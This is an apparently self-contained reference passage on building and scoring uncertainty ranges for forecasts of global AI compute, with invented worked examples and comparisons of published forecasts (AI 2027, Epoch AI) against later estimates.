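The right distribution depends on what the forecaster knows. The uniform, normal and t-distributions in this table follow JCGM, but the normal is on a logarithmic scale for quantities that are multiplied together.

| What the forecaster knows | Shape | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| A record of past cases | The record's own frequencies, with a few per cent set aside for worse outcomes | Slip |
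| A central estimate and a factor either way | Lognormal (a bell curve for the logarithm) | Chip count, performance, growth |
| A few measurements | t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve | Ratios of measured to claimed speed-up |
| Only a lowest and a highest value | Uniform | Installation lag |
| A firm minimum that is probably close to the truth | One-sided triangle, highest at the minimum | A maker's statement that it has shipped "more than" some number |
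| Two quite different outcomes | A branch with a probability | Two or four processor dies in Rubin Ultra |

The triangular distribution comes from Coignion and colleagues, who used it to estimate the number of AI-generated videos in 2026. Six companies' published counts already added up to 6.2 billion videos a year, so the researchers sampled the total from between 6.2 and 9.5 billion, with the lowest value the most likely. A bell curve centered on 6.2 billion would have put half the probability on totals below the sum of the published counts.

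Uniform distributions need some care because an expert's "highest possible value" is seldom a hard limit. When the limits are uncertain, JCGM recommends a version with sloping edges, which leaves some probability just outside the stated limits.

The t-distribution matters most for the short records that chip forecasters have. The real performance record has two entries, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.74. If two chips were enough to determine the spread, the next chip's ratio would have a 90% interval within a factor of 1.26 of the central estimate. A t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the spread itself, widens that to a factor of 2.9, or from 0.28 to 2.4. Nobody expects a chip to achieve 2.4 times its claimed speed-up, so a forecaster who gives a narrower range has to rely on engineering judgement and should say so. A few more chips would make the correction much smaller. With six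 entries, it would widen a factor of 1.3 only to about 1.4.

### Checking the result by hand

Most compute forecasts multiply their inputs, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up. For a lognormal input, a 90% interval within a factor of *f* means that ln *f* is 1.645 standard deviations. The 1.645 appears in every term, so it cancels, leaving

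$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + (\ln f_3)^2 + \dots}$$

where *F* is the factor for the total.

In an invented example, a forecast made at the start of 2026 estimates the world's compute at the end of that year. The chip count is uncertain within a factor of 1.3, performance within 1.25, and the effect of early or late launches on the total within 1.2. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.262, 0.223 and 0.182. Their squares add up to 0.152, whose square root is 0.39, and exponentiating gives a combined factor *F* of 1.48. With a central estimate of 50 million H100e, the 90% interval runs from 34 to 74 million.

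Multiplying the three factors gives 1.95 instead, which is correct only if the inputs are fully correlated, so that a low chip count always comes with low performance and late launches. If they are independent, the total has only about a 1 in 400 chance of falling below the central estimate divided by 1.95, so multiplying the worst cases gives a 99.5% interval rather than the intended 90% interval.

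The inputs are probably partly correlated, because scarce memory could delay a launch, cut the number of chips and force the maker to fit slower memory, all in the same year. For inputs with correlation ρ, the sum under the square root gains a term 2ρ ln *f*₁ ln *f*₂ for each pair. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the range in the invented example widens from a factor of 1.48 to a factor of 1.73.

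The formula assumes that the inputs multiply, so it can't handle a supply chain in which the scarcest part sets the output. It also misses the lopsided effect of launches that are often late and rarely early. The simulation is more reliable in those cases, but the formula is still useful for catching mistakes. If each input is uncertain by about a fifth and the simulation returns a factor of 4, the code probably has an error.

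#### Cautious figures at every stage

Haircuts cause a similar problem when several people each apply one. Suppose that separate teams estimate the chip count, performance and timing, and each passes on a figure that it is 80% sure the true value will exceed. The product of those figures is 29% below the central forecast, and the true total has a 93% chance of exceeding it. A figure that the total has an 80% chance of exceeding would be only 18% below the central forecast. Each team should pass on its median and range, so that whoever combines them can apply a single haircut to the total.

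### Growth and the 2030 forecast

Extending the invented forecast from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 requires a growth rate. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, this rate is uncertain within a factor of 1.22, and the true rate stays constant for all four years. The error then compounds to a factor of 1.22⁴, or 2.2. Adding the logarithm of that factor to the formula gives a combined range of a factor of 2.4 in either direction.

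Squaring each logarithm and dividing by the sum of the squares gives each input's share of the variance. Growth accounts for 81%, the chip count 9%, performance 6% and timing 4%. Knowing every launch date in advance would narrow the range only from 2.42 to 2.38. Halving the uncertainty about growth, on the logarithmic scale, would narrow it to 1.75.

| Forecast for the end of | Combined range, factor each way (invented) | Growth's share of variance | Timing's share of variance | Range with timing known exactly |
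|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.48 | 0% | 22% | 1.41 |
| 2027 | 1.55 | 21% | 17% | 1.49 |
| 2028 | 1.75 | 51% | 11% | 1.69 |
| 2030 | 2.42 | 81% | 4% | 2.38 |

Timing matters less in later years because the loss from a late chip stops growing once its ramp is over, while the total stock keeps growing. If the stock multiplies by 2.2 each year, chips delivered after 2026 make up about 96% of it at the end of 2030, so whether Rubin shipped in August or November 2026 makes almost no difference to that total. The table overstates the effect of timing because it keeps the factor at 1.2 throughout, while the invented maker's loss from a late chip became a smaller share of its output each year.

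A half-year delay to every later chip would reduce the 2030 stock by a factor of √2.2, or 1.48. But a growth rate taken from history already includes the usual delays, because the chips behind past growth were often late too. Only a change in how late chips are would need a separate allowance, and it belongs in the growth rate.

#### Does an error in growth persist?

Much of the width of the 2030 range comes from assuming that an error in the growth rate persists from year to year. If a simulation instead draws a new rate every year, fast and slow years offset each other. The uncertainty from four years of growth then falls from a factor of 2.2 to 1.49, and the combined range narrows to a factor of 1.75. Drawing a new rate every year is an easy mistake to make, because it takes only one misplaced line of code.

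Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to think about which is right. They studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with a trend, so that every year's shock stays in the level for good. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

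$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from new shocks, which partly offset each other. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the same error repeats each year. With six past changes, the trend error accounts for 14% of the variance one year ahead and 40% four years ahead.

By that standard, assuming that errors persist completely is somewhat pessimistic. However, Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to be followed by others in the same direction, which makes errors larger than independent shocks would. Their data cover costs, but compute also depends on how much companies spend. Factories, power contracts and financing last for years, so a growth rate that is too high in 2027 will probably still be too high in 2028. Assuming persistence is therefore safer for compute, and a forecaster who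 assumes otherwise should report the results under both assumptions.

### Makers who share suppliers

A forecast for the whole industry adds up several makers, and some of their errors cancel. If *n* equal makers each have a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the total has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

as a proportion of its size. Take four equal makers, again invented, each with a standard deviation of 20%. If they are independent, the figure for the total is 10%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 16%.

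A correlation around that size is plausible because a bad year at TSMC or one of the three memory suppliers hurts Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more chip makers barely reduces the uncertainty, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of 14%.

Assuming that the makers have equal market shares can also understate the uncertainty. If one maker had 70% of the market and three others had 10% each, the total would have a standard deviation of 14% even if the makers' errors were independent, and 17% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

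Correlations are hard to estimate directly, so JCGM suggests rewriting correlated inputs in terms of the independent causes behind them. In a chip forecast, each simulation run would draw TSMC's packaging capacity and the world's memory supply once and apply them to every maker, then draw the random factors specific to each maker separately. The shared draws create the correlation between makers, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess a value for the correlation coefficient, ρ.

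This approach also handles errors that offset each other. If packaging is scarce and its total is fixed, a wafer that Nvidia doesn't get may go to Google. Errors in how the makers divide the capacity then cancel completely in the total. Drawing the capacity first and then the shares preserves this cancellation, whereas drawing four separate chip counts could result in the makers using more packaging than exists.

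### Shocks that need their own branch

Some events, such as an export ban, a disruption in Taiwan or a collapse in investment, could change the total so much that they don't belong in the tail of a bell curve.

An export ban mostly changes who gets the chips. As long as buyers elsewhere want more chips than they can get, they will buy the ones that can't go to China, so China's total could fall sharply while the world total hardly changes. A forecast by country therefore needs a branch for a ban more than a global forecast does.

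A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop new chips from almost every maker at once, though installed chips would keep running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the time needed to build a chip factory at three to five years, so capacity lost in 2027 might not return until 2030 or later. If the stock would otherwise grow 2.2 times a year, each year without growth divides the eventual stock by 2.2.

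A collapse in investment would be more gradual. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chip production is unlikely to prevent the largest AI models from continuing to grow at current rates until 2030, but only if investment continues. If annual growth dropped from 2.2x to 1.5x and stayed there, the 2030 stock would be 22% of the original forecast.

Suppose that in the invented forecast, all such shocks together have a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and one would cut the stock by three quarters. Without a shock, the stock grows from 50 million H100e by a factor of 2.2 a year, to a median of 1.2 billion with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 2.8 billion. Including the chance of a shock lowers the median to 1.1 billion and the bottom of the interval to 0.3 billion, but leaves the top at 2.8 billion.

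Widening the bell curve until it reached 0.3 billion would be a simpler way to account for the risk of a war, but it would also stretch the top to about 4.9 billion. The chance of exceeding 2.8 billion would rise from 5% to 15%, even though the risk of a war is no reason to expect a compute boom.

A 90% interval can also leave out a shock entirely. A 10% chance over four years is about 2.6% a year, and an event with a 2.6% chance can fall within the 5% that the interval excludes at each end. A forecaster should therefore state the shock's probability and size separately, even when the combined interval includes it. The 10% is a judgement, because there is no record of past Taiwan disruptions from which to estimate it.

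### How published models do it

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) and the model-count forecast by Kumar and Manning handle uncertainty in almost opposite ways. GATE models how AI automation could affect the economy. Its compute growth follows from how much an imaginary planner chooses to invest in chips, factories and research, rather than being drawn from a distribution. Expanding the stock of compute quickly costs extra, to represent supply-chain bottlenecks. The user picks a value for each input, or loads a preset such as the medians or the 5th or 95th percentiles, and gets one path for each set of values.

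This design is good for testing what would happen if, say, chip factories took twice as long to expand, but it doesn't give a 90% interval. A run with every input at its 5th percentile isn't a 5th-percentile outcome, because the inputs are unlikely to all be that unfavourable at once. If the result depended equally on just four independent inputs, and all four were set to their unfavourable 5th percentiles, the chance of a worse result would be 1 in 2,000. GATE's optional uncertainty feature covers how much compute automation will require, not how much chipmakers will supply.

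Kumar and Manning produce an interval from 1,000 runs, each of which draws a growth rate, the share of training compute that goes to the largest model, and how the rest is divided among smaller ones. Their 90% interval for the number of models above 10²⁵ operations of training compute is 18–27 at the end of 2024 and 103–306 at the end of 2028. The interval widens from a factor of about 1.2 either side of its geometric midpoint to a factor of about 1.7.

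Kumar and Manning's range for the growth rate depends heavily on how they weighted two estimates. One was 6.3 times a year, from past training runs, and the other was 3.4, from Dean's forecast, which includes a rising share of chips used for AI. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, arrived at 4.1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The resulting 90% interval is 3.3 to 4.9, which excludes the estimate from past training runs. It is almost exactly a factor of 1.22 each way, the same as in the invented forecast. An interval from 3.4 to 6.3 would be a factor of 1.36 each way, which would compound over four years to a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.2. Kumar and Manning call their weighting subjective and give results for other weights.

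The ranges in both models are based on little data. Kumar and Manning write that they often had only six historical data points for setting an interval. With so few points, leaving one out can change the whole range. For the largest model's share of compute, for example, they excluded the 2018 value of 78% as an outlier and sampled values between 5% and 50%.

Many of GATE's inputs rest on one or two sources. Epoch AI takes the rate at which chips wear out from one supercomputer, Titan, whose 18,688 GPUs ran from 2012 to 2019. It estimates global spending on hardware research from five companies' accounts and a rule of thumb about the rest, then allows a factor of ten either way. It has better evidence for the time needed to expand chip production, from a study of 635 factory projects that took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, but it still sets the range by halving and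 doubling a central value of two years. These limits are sensible for exploring a model, but they are not measured 90% intervals.

A third design combines the two approaches. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses three scenarios for the inputs that could vary most, including investment, and simulates chip performance and other inputs within each. By 2030 the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The corresponding numbers of models above 10²⁶ operations are 61, 235 and 528. Uncertainty about hardware efficiency made little difference to these counts.

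Before finalizing its scenarios, Epoch AI added up the electricity that all the projected training would need. The total was too high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest 2030 cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. A similar check would help any simulation, because random draws will sometimes produce more chips than the available power could run.

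Epoch AI's scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can combine them into a single 90% interval, and they omit wars, natural disasters and the effects of regulation. The best approach for chip forecasts is probably to keep Epoch AI's structure, give each scenario a probability, and add a branch for shocks.

### Reporting the result

JCGM asks for a central estimate, its standard deviation, the interval and the probability that the interval is meant to cover. The report should also mention whether the interval leaves equal chances at both ends or is the shortest one possible. These differ for lopsided distributions, which include almost every compute forecast. A chip forecast needs a few more details, namely the date, whether the figure is a stock or a flow, whether it counts shipped or running chips, and the number format behind the H100e. For the invented forecast, all of this fits in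 a few lines:

The median forecast for the world stock of AI compute in running chips at the end of 2030 is 1.2 billion H100e at 16 bits, with an equal-tailed 90% interval of 0.5 to 2.8 billion (standard deviation of the logarithm 0.54). Uncertainty about growth accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. These figures assume no major shock to supply or investment. Such a shock has a 10% chance and would lower the median to about 0.3 billion.

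The unrounded median is 1,171 million. Reporting all four digits would suggest that the forecaster can distinguish 1,171 million from 1,172 million, but the interval runs from less than half the median to more than double it. JCGM considers one or two significant digits enough for the uncertainty, with the estimate rounded to match. Extra digits belong only in intermediate calculations, where rounding errors would accumulate, and in comparisons such as 2.42 against 2.38, where the small difference matters.

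Even careful simulations often break this rule. In their mass-adoption scenario, Coignion and colleagues put 2030 emissions from AI video at 42.9 million tonnes, with a range of 7.8 to 135.7 million. "About 40 million, from 8 to 140 million" would have been just as informative. Their reporting is otherwise a good model. They keep the demand scenarios separate, and they rank the inputs by varying each one while holding the others at their medians. They also warn against adding up medians, because the medians for the parts of their 2026 footprint sum to about 5% less than the median for the whole.

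Many readers need the chance of passing a particular threshold more than they need an interval. A grid planner who has prepared for 2 billion H100e, for example, wants to know how likely the world is to have more. The forecaster can estimate this from the share of simulation runs above that level. In the invented forecast without a shock, that share is about 16%.

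## Testing the method against past forecasts

The only way to test a forecaster's 90% intervals is to compare old ones with what happened. This is difficult for AI compute because most published forecasts don't give a range, and the outcomes are themselves estimates. A handful of forecasts have now reached their dates, and most were too low. That is a problem for anyone planning to reduce a forecast total to allow for late chips and overstated performance.

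### How to score a range

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value. For 90% intervals it should be close to 90%, but a short record is weak evidence. A forecaster with ten independent and perfectly calibrated intervals has a 35% chance of ten hits and a 7% chance of three or more misses. If the intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, there is still a 38% chance of eight or more hits. Ten intervals about the same year provide even less evidence, because one surprise can make them all miss.

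Coverage also has a loophole. An interval from zero to a trillion chips always contains the truth and is of no use to anybody. The interval score closes the loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *x*, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l-x) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ x-u)$$

where α is the probability left outside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each unit by which the truth falls outside costs 20.

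Under this scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds a penalty of 1 for the extra width, but it removes a penalty of up to 20 if the true value is higher. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper end is the 95th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 5th.

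Suppose the true value is 20 million H100e and three invented forecasters gave these intervals. The last column applies the formula to logarithms, which suits quantities stated as factors.

| Interval, millions | Width | Penalty | Score | Score on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 17 to 19 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 1.14 |
| 5 to 60 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 2.48 |

The narrow interval missed the true value by only a million, but its score is twice as bad as the sensible interval's. The very wide interval scores worst, even though it contained the true value.

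Whether a forecast range proves right can depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, cites expectations that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year. Epoch AI's later estimates add up to 2.7 million, well outside the range, but they include H200s. If the range is treated as a 90% interval, though nobody claimed it was one, it scores 6.1 on logarithms, worse than the 1.4 that a range within a factor of 2 of the same midpoint would have scored. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* mentions an analyst's prediction that H200s would make up most Hopper sales from the middle of 2024. If that happened, Nvidia shipped fewer than 2 million plain H100s, and the range was right. A compute forecast should still count the H200s, since they do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s.

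### AI 2027's total for 2025

In April 2025, Dean's supplement to AI 2027 forecast that the world would have 18 million H100e of AI compute at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Dean's forecast was about 10% too low, which is a very good result for a quantity growing so quickly.

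The forecast may also have been too high. Dean counted "available" compute, and not every chip sold is running. Epoch AI puts the running total at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The forecast was 13% above the first figure and 50% above the second. The actual total is also uncertain, so a difference of 10% may not be meaningful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that most of its intervals for individual chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median.

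The forecast total was close partly because an overestimate of the starting stock offset an underestimate of growth. Dean's estimate of the stock at the end of 2024 was 8.5 million, and the forecast had it growing to 2.1 times that size in 2025. Epoch AI found that the stock tripled that year, which implies that it started the year at only about 6.7 million.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ estimate |
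|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024, millions of H100e | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.27 |
| Growth during 2025 | 2.1 times | 3 times | 0.71 |
| Stock at the end of 2025, millions of H100e | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |

With the right starting point and the same growth rate, Dean would have forecast 14 million. Some of the excess in the starting estimate seems to come from Google's chips. For 2023, Dean estimated 1.2 million H100e from Nvidia and 0.8 million from everyone else, mostly Google. Epoch AI's figures for that year add up to 1.1 million for Nvidia but only 0.2 million for Google's TPUs.

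A forecaster who checked only the total would keep using a growth rate that had just proved too low. Having the right starting point would then matter less each year as the growth error compounded.

#### The Rubin error

Dean also expected Rubin to reach 6 petaFLOP/s (6,000 trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's figure is 4 petaFLOP/s, so the forecast was 50% too high. Both are dense figures, since Dean's list gives the H100 its dense rating of 1 petaFLOP/s.

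Dean built the estimate from three improvements over the B200: a processor 1.2 times as large, a 1.7-fold gain from TSMC's newer manufacturing process, and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else. These multiply to 2.2, which Dean rounded up. The actual improvement was 1.6-fold at 16 bits and about 3.5-fold at 8 bits, so Nvidia appears to have used much of the extra silicon for lower-precision arithmetic.

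None of this affected the total for 2025, because Rubin hadn't shipped, but it will matter for 2027. Dean expected the world to make processor silicon equal in area to 25 million H100s that year, with 2.4 times the H100's performance for the same area. If Rubin is 2.4 times the H100's size, as Dean assumed, it actually has about 1.7 times the H100's performance per unit of area at 16 bits. If all the chips made in 2027 were like Rubin and the rest of the forecast were correct, the year would add 42 million H100e instead of 60 million.

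#### What a haircut would have done

Dean gave no range, so nobody can score the forecast's coverage, but we can still use it to test the ranges in this reference. The invented one-year forecast had a 90% interval within a factor of 1.48 either way. Around 18 million, that gives 12.2 to 26.6 million. This range contains the estimate of chips sold and the higher estimate of chips running, but the lower estimate of chips running falls just below it.

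A blanket adjustment for late chips would have done worse. Moving Dean's curve half a year later would have lowered its figure from 18 million to 12 million, 40% below the number sold. The lower figure would have matched the number of chips running only if installation took two quarters, and in that case the error came from the installed share rather than from late chips.

AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 forecast in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found compute growth "mostly on pace", except perhaps for the largest training run. Overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was slower, at about 65% of the predicted speed. Seven of the fifteen predictions it graded were about compute.

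### The tests for 2026 and 2027

Dean's next two forecast totals are 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The evidence so far suggests that the 2026 figure will be slightly low or almost exactly right, again depending on which chips are included.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. The projection starts from the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's totals imply sales of about 4 million H100e in that quarter, and the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million. If sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, makers would sell 29 to 33 million H100e in 2026.

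| End of year, millions of H100e | Dean's forecast | Sold, if the trend holds | Running, with a one-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 49 to 53 | 39 to 42 |
| 2027 | 100 | 123 to 136 | 98 to 108 |

Other recent figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, 20 million would become 52 million. The same page reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100e, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

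One report implies a higher total than the trend does. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That puts the world total at about 44 million H100e as early as July, when the trend implies that makers had sold only 31 to 33 million. But some of the sites are still under construction, so the calculation probably compares future capacity with present capacity, which makes it weak evidence that the forecast has already come true.

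The table's last row is much less certain. Bogaart and colleagues mention some signs that growth is slowing, though these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If annual sales only doubled in 2027, the low end of the range for the total sold would be about 108 million.

The choice of unit could matter more than the trend. Epoch AI calculates H100e from dense 8-bit arithmetic, while Dean compared Nvidia's chips at 16 bits, so a Rubin counts for more than twice as much in Epoch AI's totals as in Dean's. Using Dean's production figures and again assuming that every chip made in 2027 resembles Rubin, the stock at the end of that year would be 82 million H100e at 16 bits and 132 million at 8 bits. The forecast would therefore be too high when measured at 16 bits and too low at 8 bits.

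Whoever scores these forecasts should therefore decide now whether to count chips sold or chips running, which number format to measure performance in, whose estimate to use, and the date on which to take it. The date matters because estimates of past sales keep changing, as Epoch AI's did for Trainium2, so the same forecast can look right on one date and wrong two months later.

### Epoch AI's range for 2030

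Epoch AI's August 2024 paper is the source of a widely repeated range for 2030, from 20 million to 400 million H100e, with a median of 100 million. If the range is read as a forecast of the world's supply, it looks far too low, because on the trend above the world passes 100 million in 2027.

But the range is Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips one company could devote to a single training run, not of the world's supply. It assumed that competing labs would divide the world's data-centre GPUs, with one lab holding 10% to 40% and using about 80% of its share for training and the rest to serve its users. The range is easy to mistake for world supply because the same paper also gives 100 million as the number of chips the world would need to produce to continue the trend in training runs. In that calculation, a single run uses almost 20 million chips and a lab gets a fifth of the total.

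If the lab has 20% of the world's chips, the middle of its estimated share, and uses 80% of them for training, one run uses 16% of the world's chips. The median of 100 million chips then implies roughly 625 million worldwide, and the range implies about 125 million to 2.5 billion. Growing from 49 million at the end of 2026 to those totals by the end of 2030 would require the following growth.

| Chips for one training run | Implied world stock | Growth needed from 2026 to 2030 |
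|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 125 million | 1.3 times a year |
| 100 million | 625 million | 1.9 times a year |
| 400 million | 2.5 billion | 2.7 times a year |

The stock has recently grown by about 2.6 times a year, close to the top of the range. It could grow more slowly and still exceed the median.

The individual assumptions have held up well and, if anything, were too low. Epoch AI expected production of GPU silicon to grow by 30% to 100% a year. It cited projections that TSMC could package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and that this capacity would grow 60% a year to about 87,000 by the end of 2026. Estimates for the end of 2026 now range from 90,000 to 140,000, which implies growth of 63% to 103% a year.

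Evidence from a single lab supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that its compute had been growing roughly fourfold each year. To have 100 million H100e for one run in 2030 and another 25 million for its users, OpenAI would need to increase its compute only 2.4-fold each year. Fourfold growth can't last until then, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic together already used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute. Within a few years, the leading labs could expand only about as fast as the world's supply.

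The range can't be scored yet because four years remain. It is wide, at about a factor of 4.5 either side of its middle, but it had to cover more than six years of growth as well as the lab's share. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, expects compute to keep growing through 2030. According to the report, growth could slow if investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips or energy run short, and it could speed up if AI automates enough research.

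### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

For the past three years, forecasts of total compute have proved too low, even though chips tend to arrive late.

Nvidia's revenue provides the longest test. In its 2024 paper, Epoch AI cites two forecasts of market growth. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year for five years, and AMD expected 70% a year for data-centre chips through 2027. The table applies those rates to the $47.5 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia earned in the year to January 2024.

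| Nvidia's year to | At 50% a year | At 70% a year | Actual data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $71 billion | $81 billion | $115 billion |
| January 2026 | $107 billion | $137 billion | About $183 billion |
| January 2027 | $160 billion | $233 billion | $272 billion in the first nine months |

The first actual figure comes from Epoch AI. The second is the $131 billion that Nvidia had earned by October 2025 plus a final quarter assumed equal to the one before it, so it is probably an underestimate. Revenue beat the more optimistic forecast by 43% one year ahead and by at least a third two years ahead. Three years ahead, it passed that forecast with one quarter of the year still to come. The test isn't perfectly fair, since TSMC and AMD were forecasting a whole market and Nvidia could have gained share. But Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion,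 110% more than a year earlier, and a change in market share can't explain much of that growth.

The companies that buy the chips also underestimated their own spending. According to figures Dean collected, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned at the start of 2025 to spend $320 billion that year, 42% more than their $226 billion in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70%, which would put the total about a fifth above plan, though this is approximate because the companies' financial years and definitions differ. Dean expected total spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026. By May, Epoch AI expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during the year.

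Forecasters of AI revenue made the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey run by the AI Digest. AI Futures Project reports that the survey's respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. But they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. They predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%.

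#### Money and compute

Spending exceeded its forecast by more than compute did. If spending in 2026 reaches about $1 trillion, it will be some 65% above Dean's figure, while the 29 to 33 million H100e sold will be 17% to 32% above Dean's 25 million. The two spending figures may not use exactly the same definition. Even so, some of the extra money probably went on higher prices, since the hourly rent for a GPU had risen by about 30% by May, and some probably went on buildings for later chips. Raising the compute forecast in proportion to spending would have made it too high.

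#### A haircut on dates, not on totals

The world's total compute can grow quickly even when new chips are late. In May 2024 Huang gave investors a schedule for Blackwell that the chip missed by about six months, but in the following year the world's stock of compute tripled. Buyers took Hopper chips while they waited. The total can also keep growing before the newest chip has added anything to it. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia hadn't booked any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, yet the compute added each quarter had kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

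An allowance for lateness therefore belongs on the date of a particular chip. If the forecaster builds the total from individual products, the later date automatically changes the total, with older chips filling part of the gap. If the forecaster projects the total from past growth, it already includes the usual delays. Neither method calls for taking another 10% or 20% off at the end, and doing so would have made the forecast worse in every comparison above that uses chips sold or money spent.

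A forecast needs the full delay when one supplier or product accounts for nearly all the compute. For example, a laboratory that has ordered only Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks can't make up for late chips with Blackwells elsewhere in the world.

#### Is a boom a fair sample?

A serious objection to drawing lessons from these years is that all the forecasts come from a single investment boom, and forecasts made during a boom are too low for as long as it lasts. Six forecasts in this section were too low: H100 shipments in 2024, the stock of compute in 2025, Nvidia's revenue, the hyperscalers' spending, total AI spending and the AI companies' revenue. If forecasters had no bias, the chance of all six being too low would be 1 in 64 if the forecasts were independent, but nearer 1 in 2 if a single surge of investment caused all six shortfalls.

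The correct figure is much closer to the second. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from the hyperscalers' spending, and they spend because the AI companies' revenue is growing. A collapse would reverse the direction of all six errors at once. Epoch AI warns that spending is not guaranteed to grow rapidly after 2026, because the buildout already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the largest labs had absorbed the spare compute, they could keep growing fourfold only if global AI spending more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

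The objection is right that the record doesn't justify raising the forecast total. But it doesn't justify reducing the total for late chips either, because such a reduction is the wrong way to account for a financial collapse. The risk of a collapse belongs in a separate scenario, with the central estimate for the total left unchanged.

### Building a range from past errors

Forecasters can also base the width of the range on their past errors instead of judging each input. They collect old forecasts made as far ahead as the new one, calculate the logarithm of outcome divided by forecast for each, and put a distribution with the same spread as those logarithms around the new forecast. The range then accounts for causes of error that nobody thought to model.

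Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this method on the US Energy Information Administration's annual projections. The agency gave scenarios, such as high and low economic growth, but no probabilities, and its past projections had sometimes missed by several hundred per cent. The researchers built distributions from earlier errors, applied them to later projections and scored the results with a measure that is related to the interval score but covers the whole distribution. A simple bell curve fitted to past errors did comparatively well across many energy quantities and beat the agency's own scenarios.

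Four of the errors above are enough for a rough test of the method. They come from forecasts made about a year ahead or less. For Nvidia's revenue, the table uses AMD's more accurate growth rate.

| Forecast | Outcome ÷ forecast | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of compute, end of 2025 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Hyperscalers' spending, 2025 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, year to January 2025 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
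| H100s and H200s shipped in 2024, against the middle of the range | 1.54 | 0.43 |

The root mean square of these errors is 0.30. A normal distribution with that standard deviation gives a 90% interval within a factor of 1.6 of the forecast. With only four cases, a t-distribution is safer, and it widens the factor to 1.9. If someone adopted Dean's 100 million today as a forecast for the end of 2027, the interval would run from 53 million to 190 million.

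The calculation is designed to ignore the direction of the errors. Outcomes averaged about 31% above the forecasts, and a forecaster could raise the central estimate by that much, but this would be a bet that the boom continues. The four errors also overlap and mix forecasts of money with forecasts of chips, so the factor of 1.9 is only a first guess. It is still wider than the factor of 1.48 from combining the inputs in the invented forecast, as one would expect if forecasters overlook some sources of error.

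#### Four years ahead

No record of four-year compute forecasts exists, so the error range for a longer forecast has to come from past values of the quantity being forecast. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error variance, $K^2(\tau + \tau^2/m)$, can give this range. They tested the formula on their cost data by making forecasts from earlier dates, using only the years just before each date, and comparing the errors with the predicted spread.

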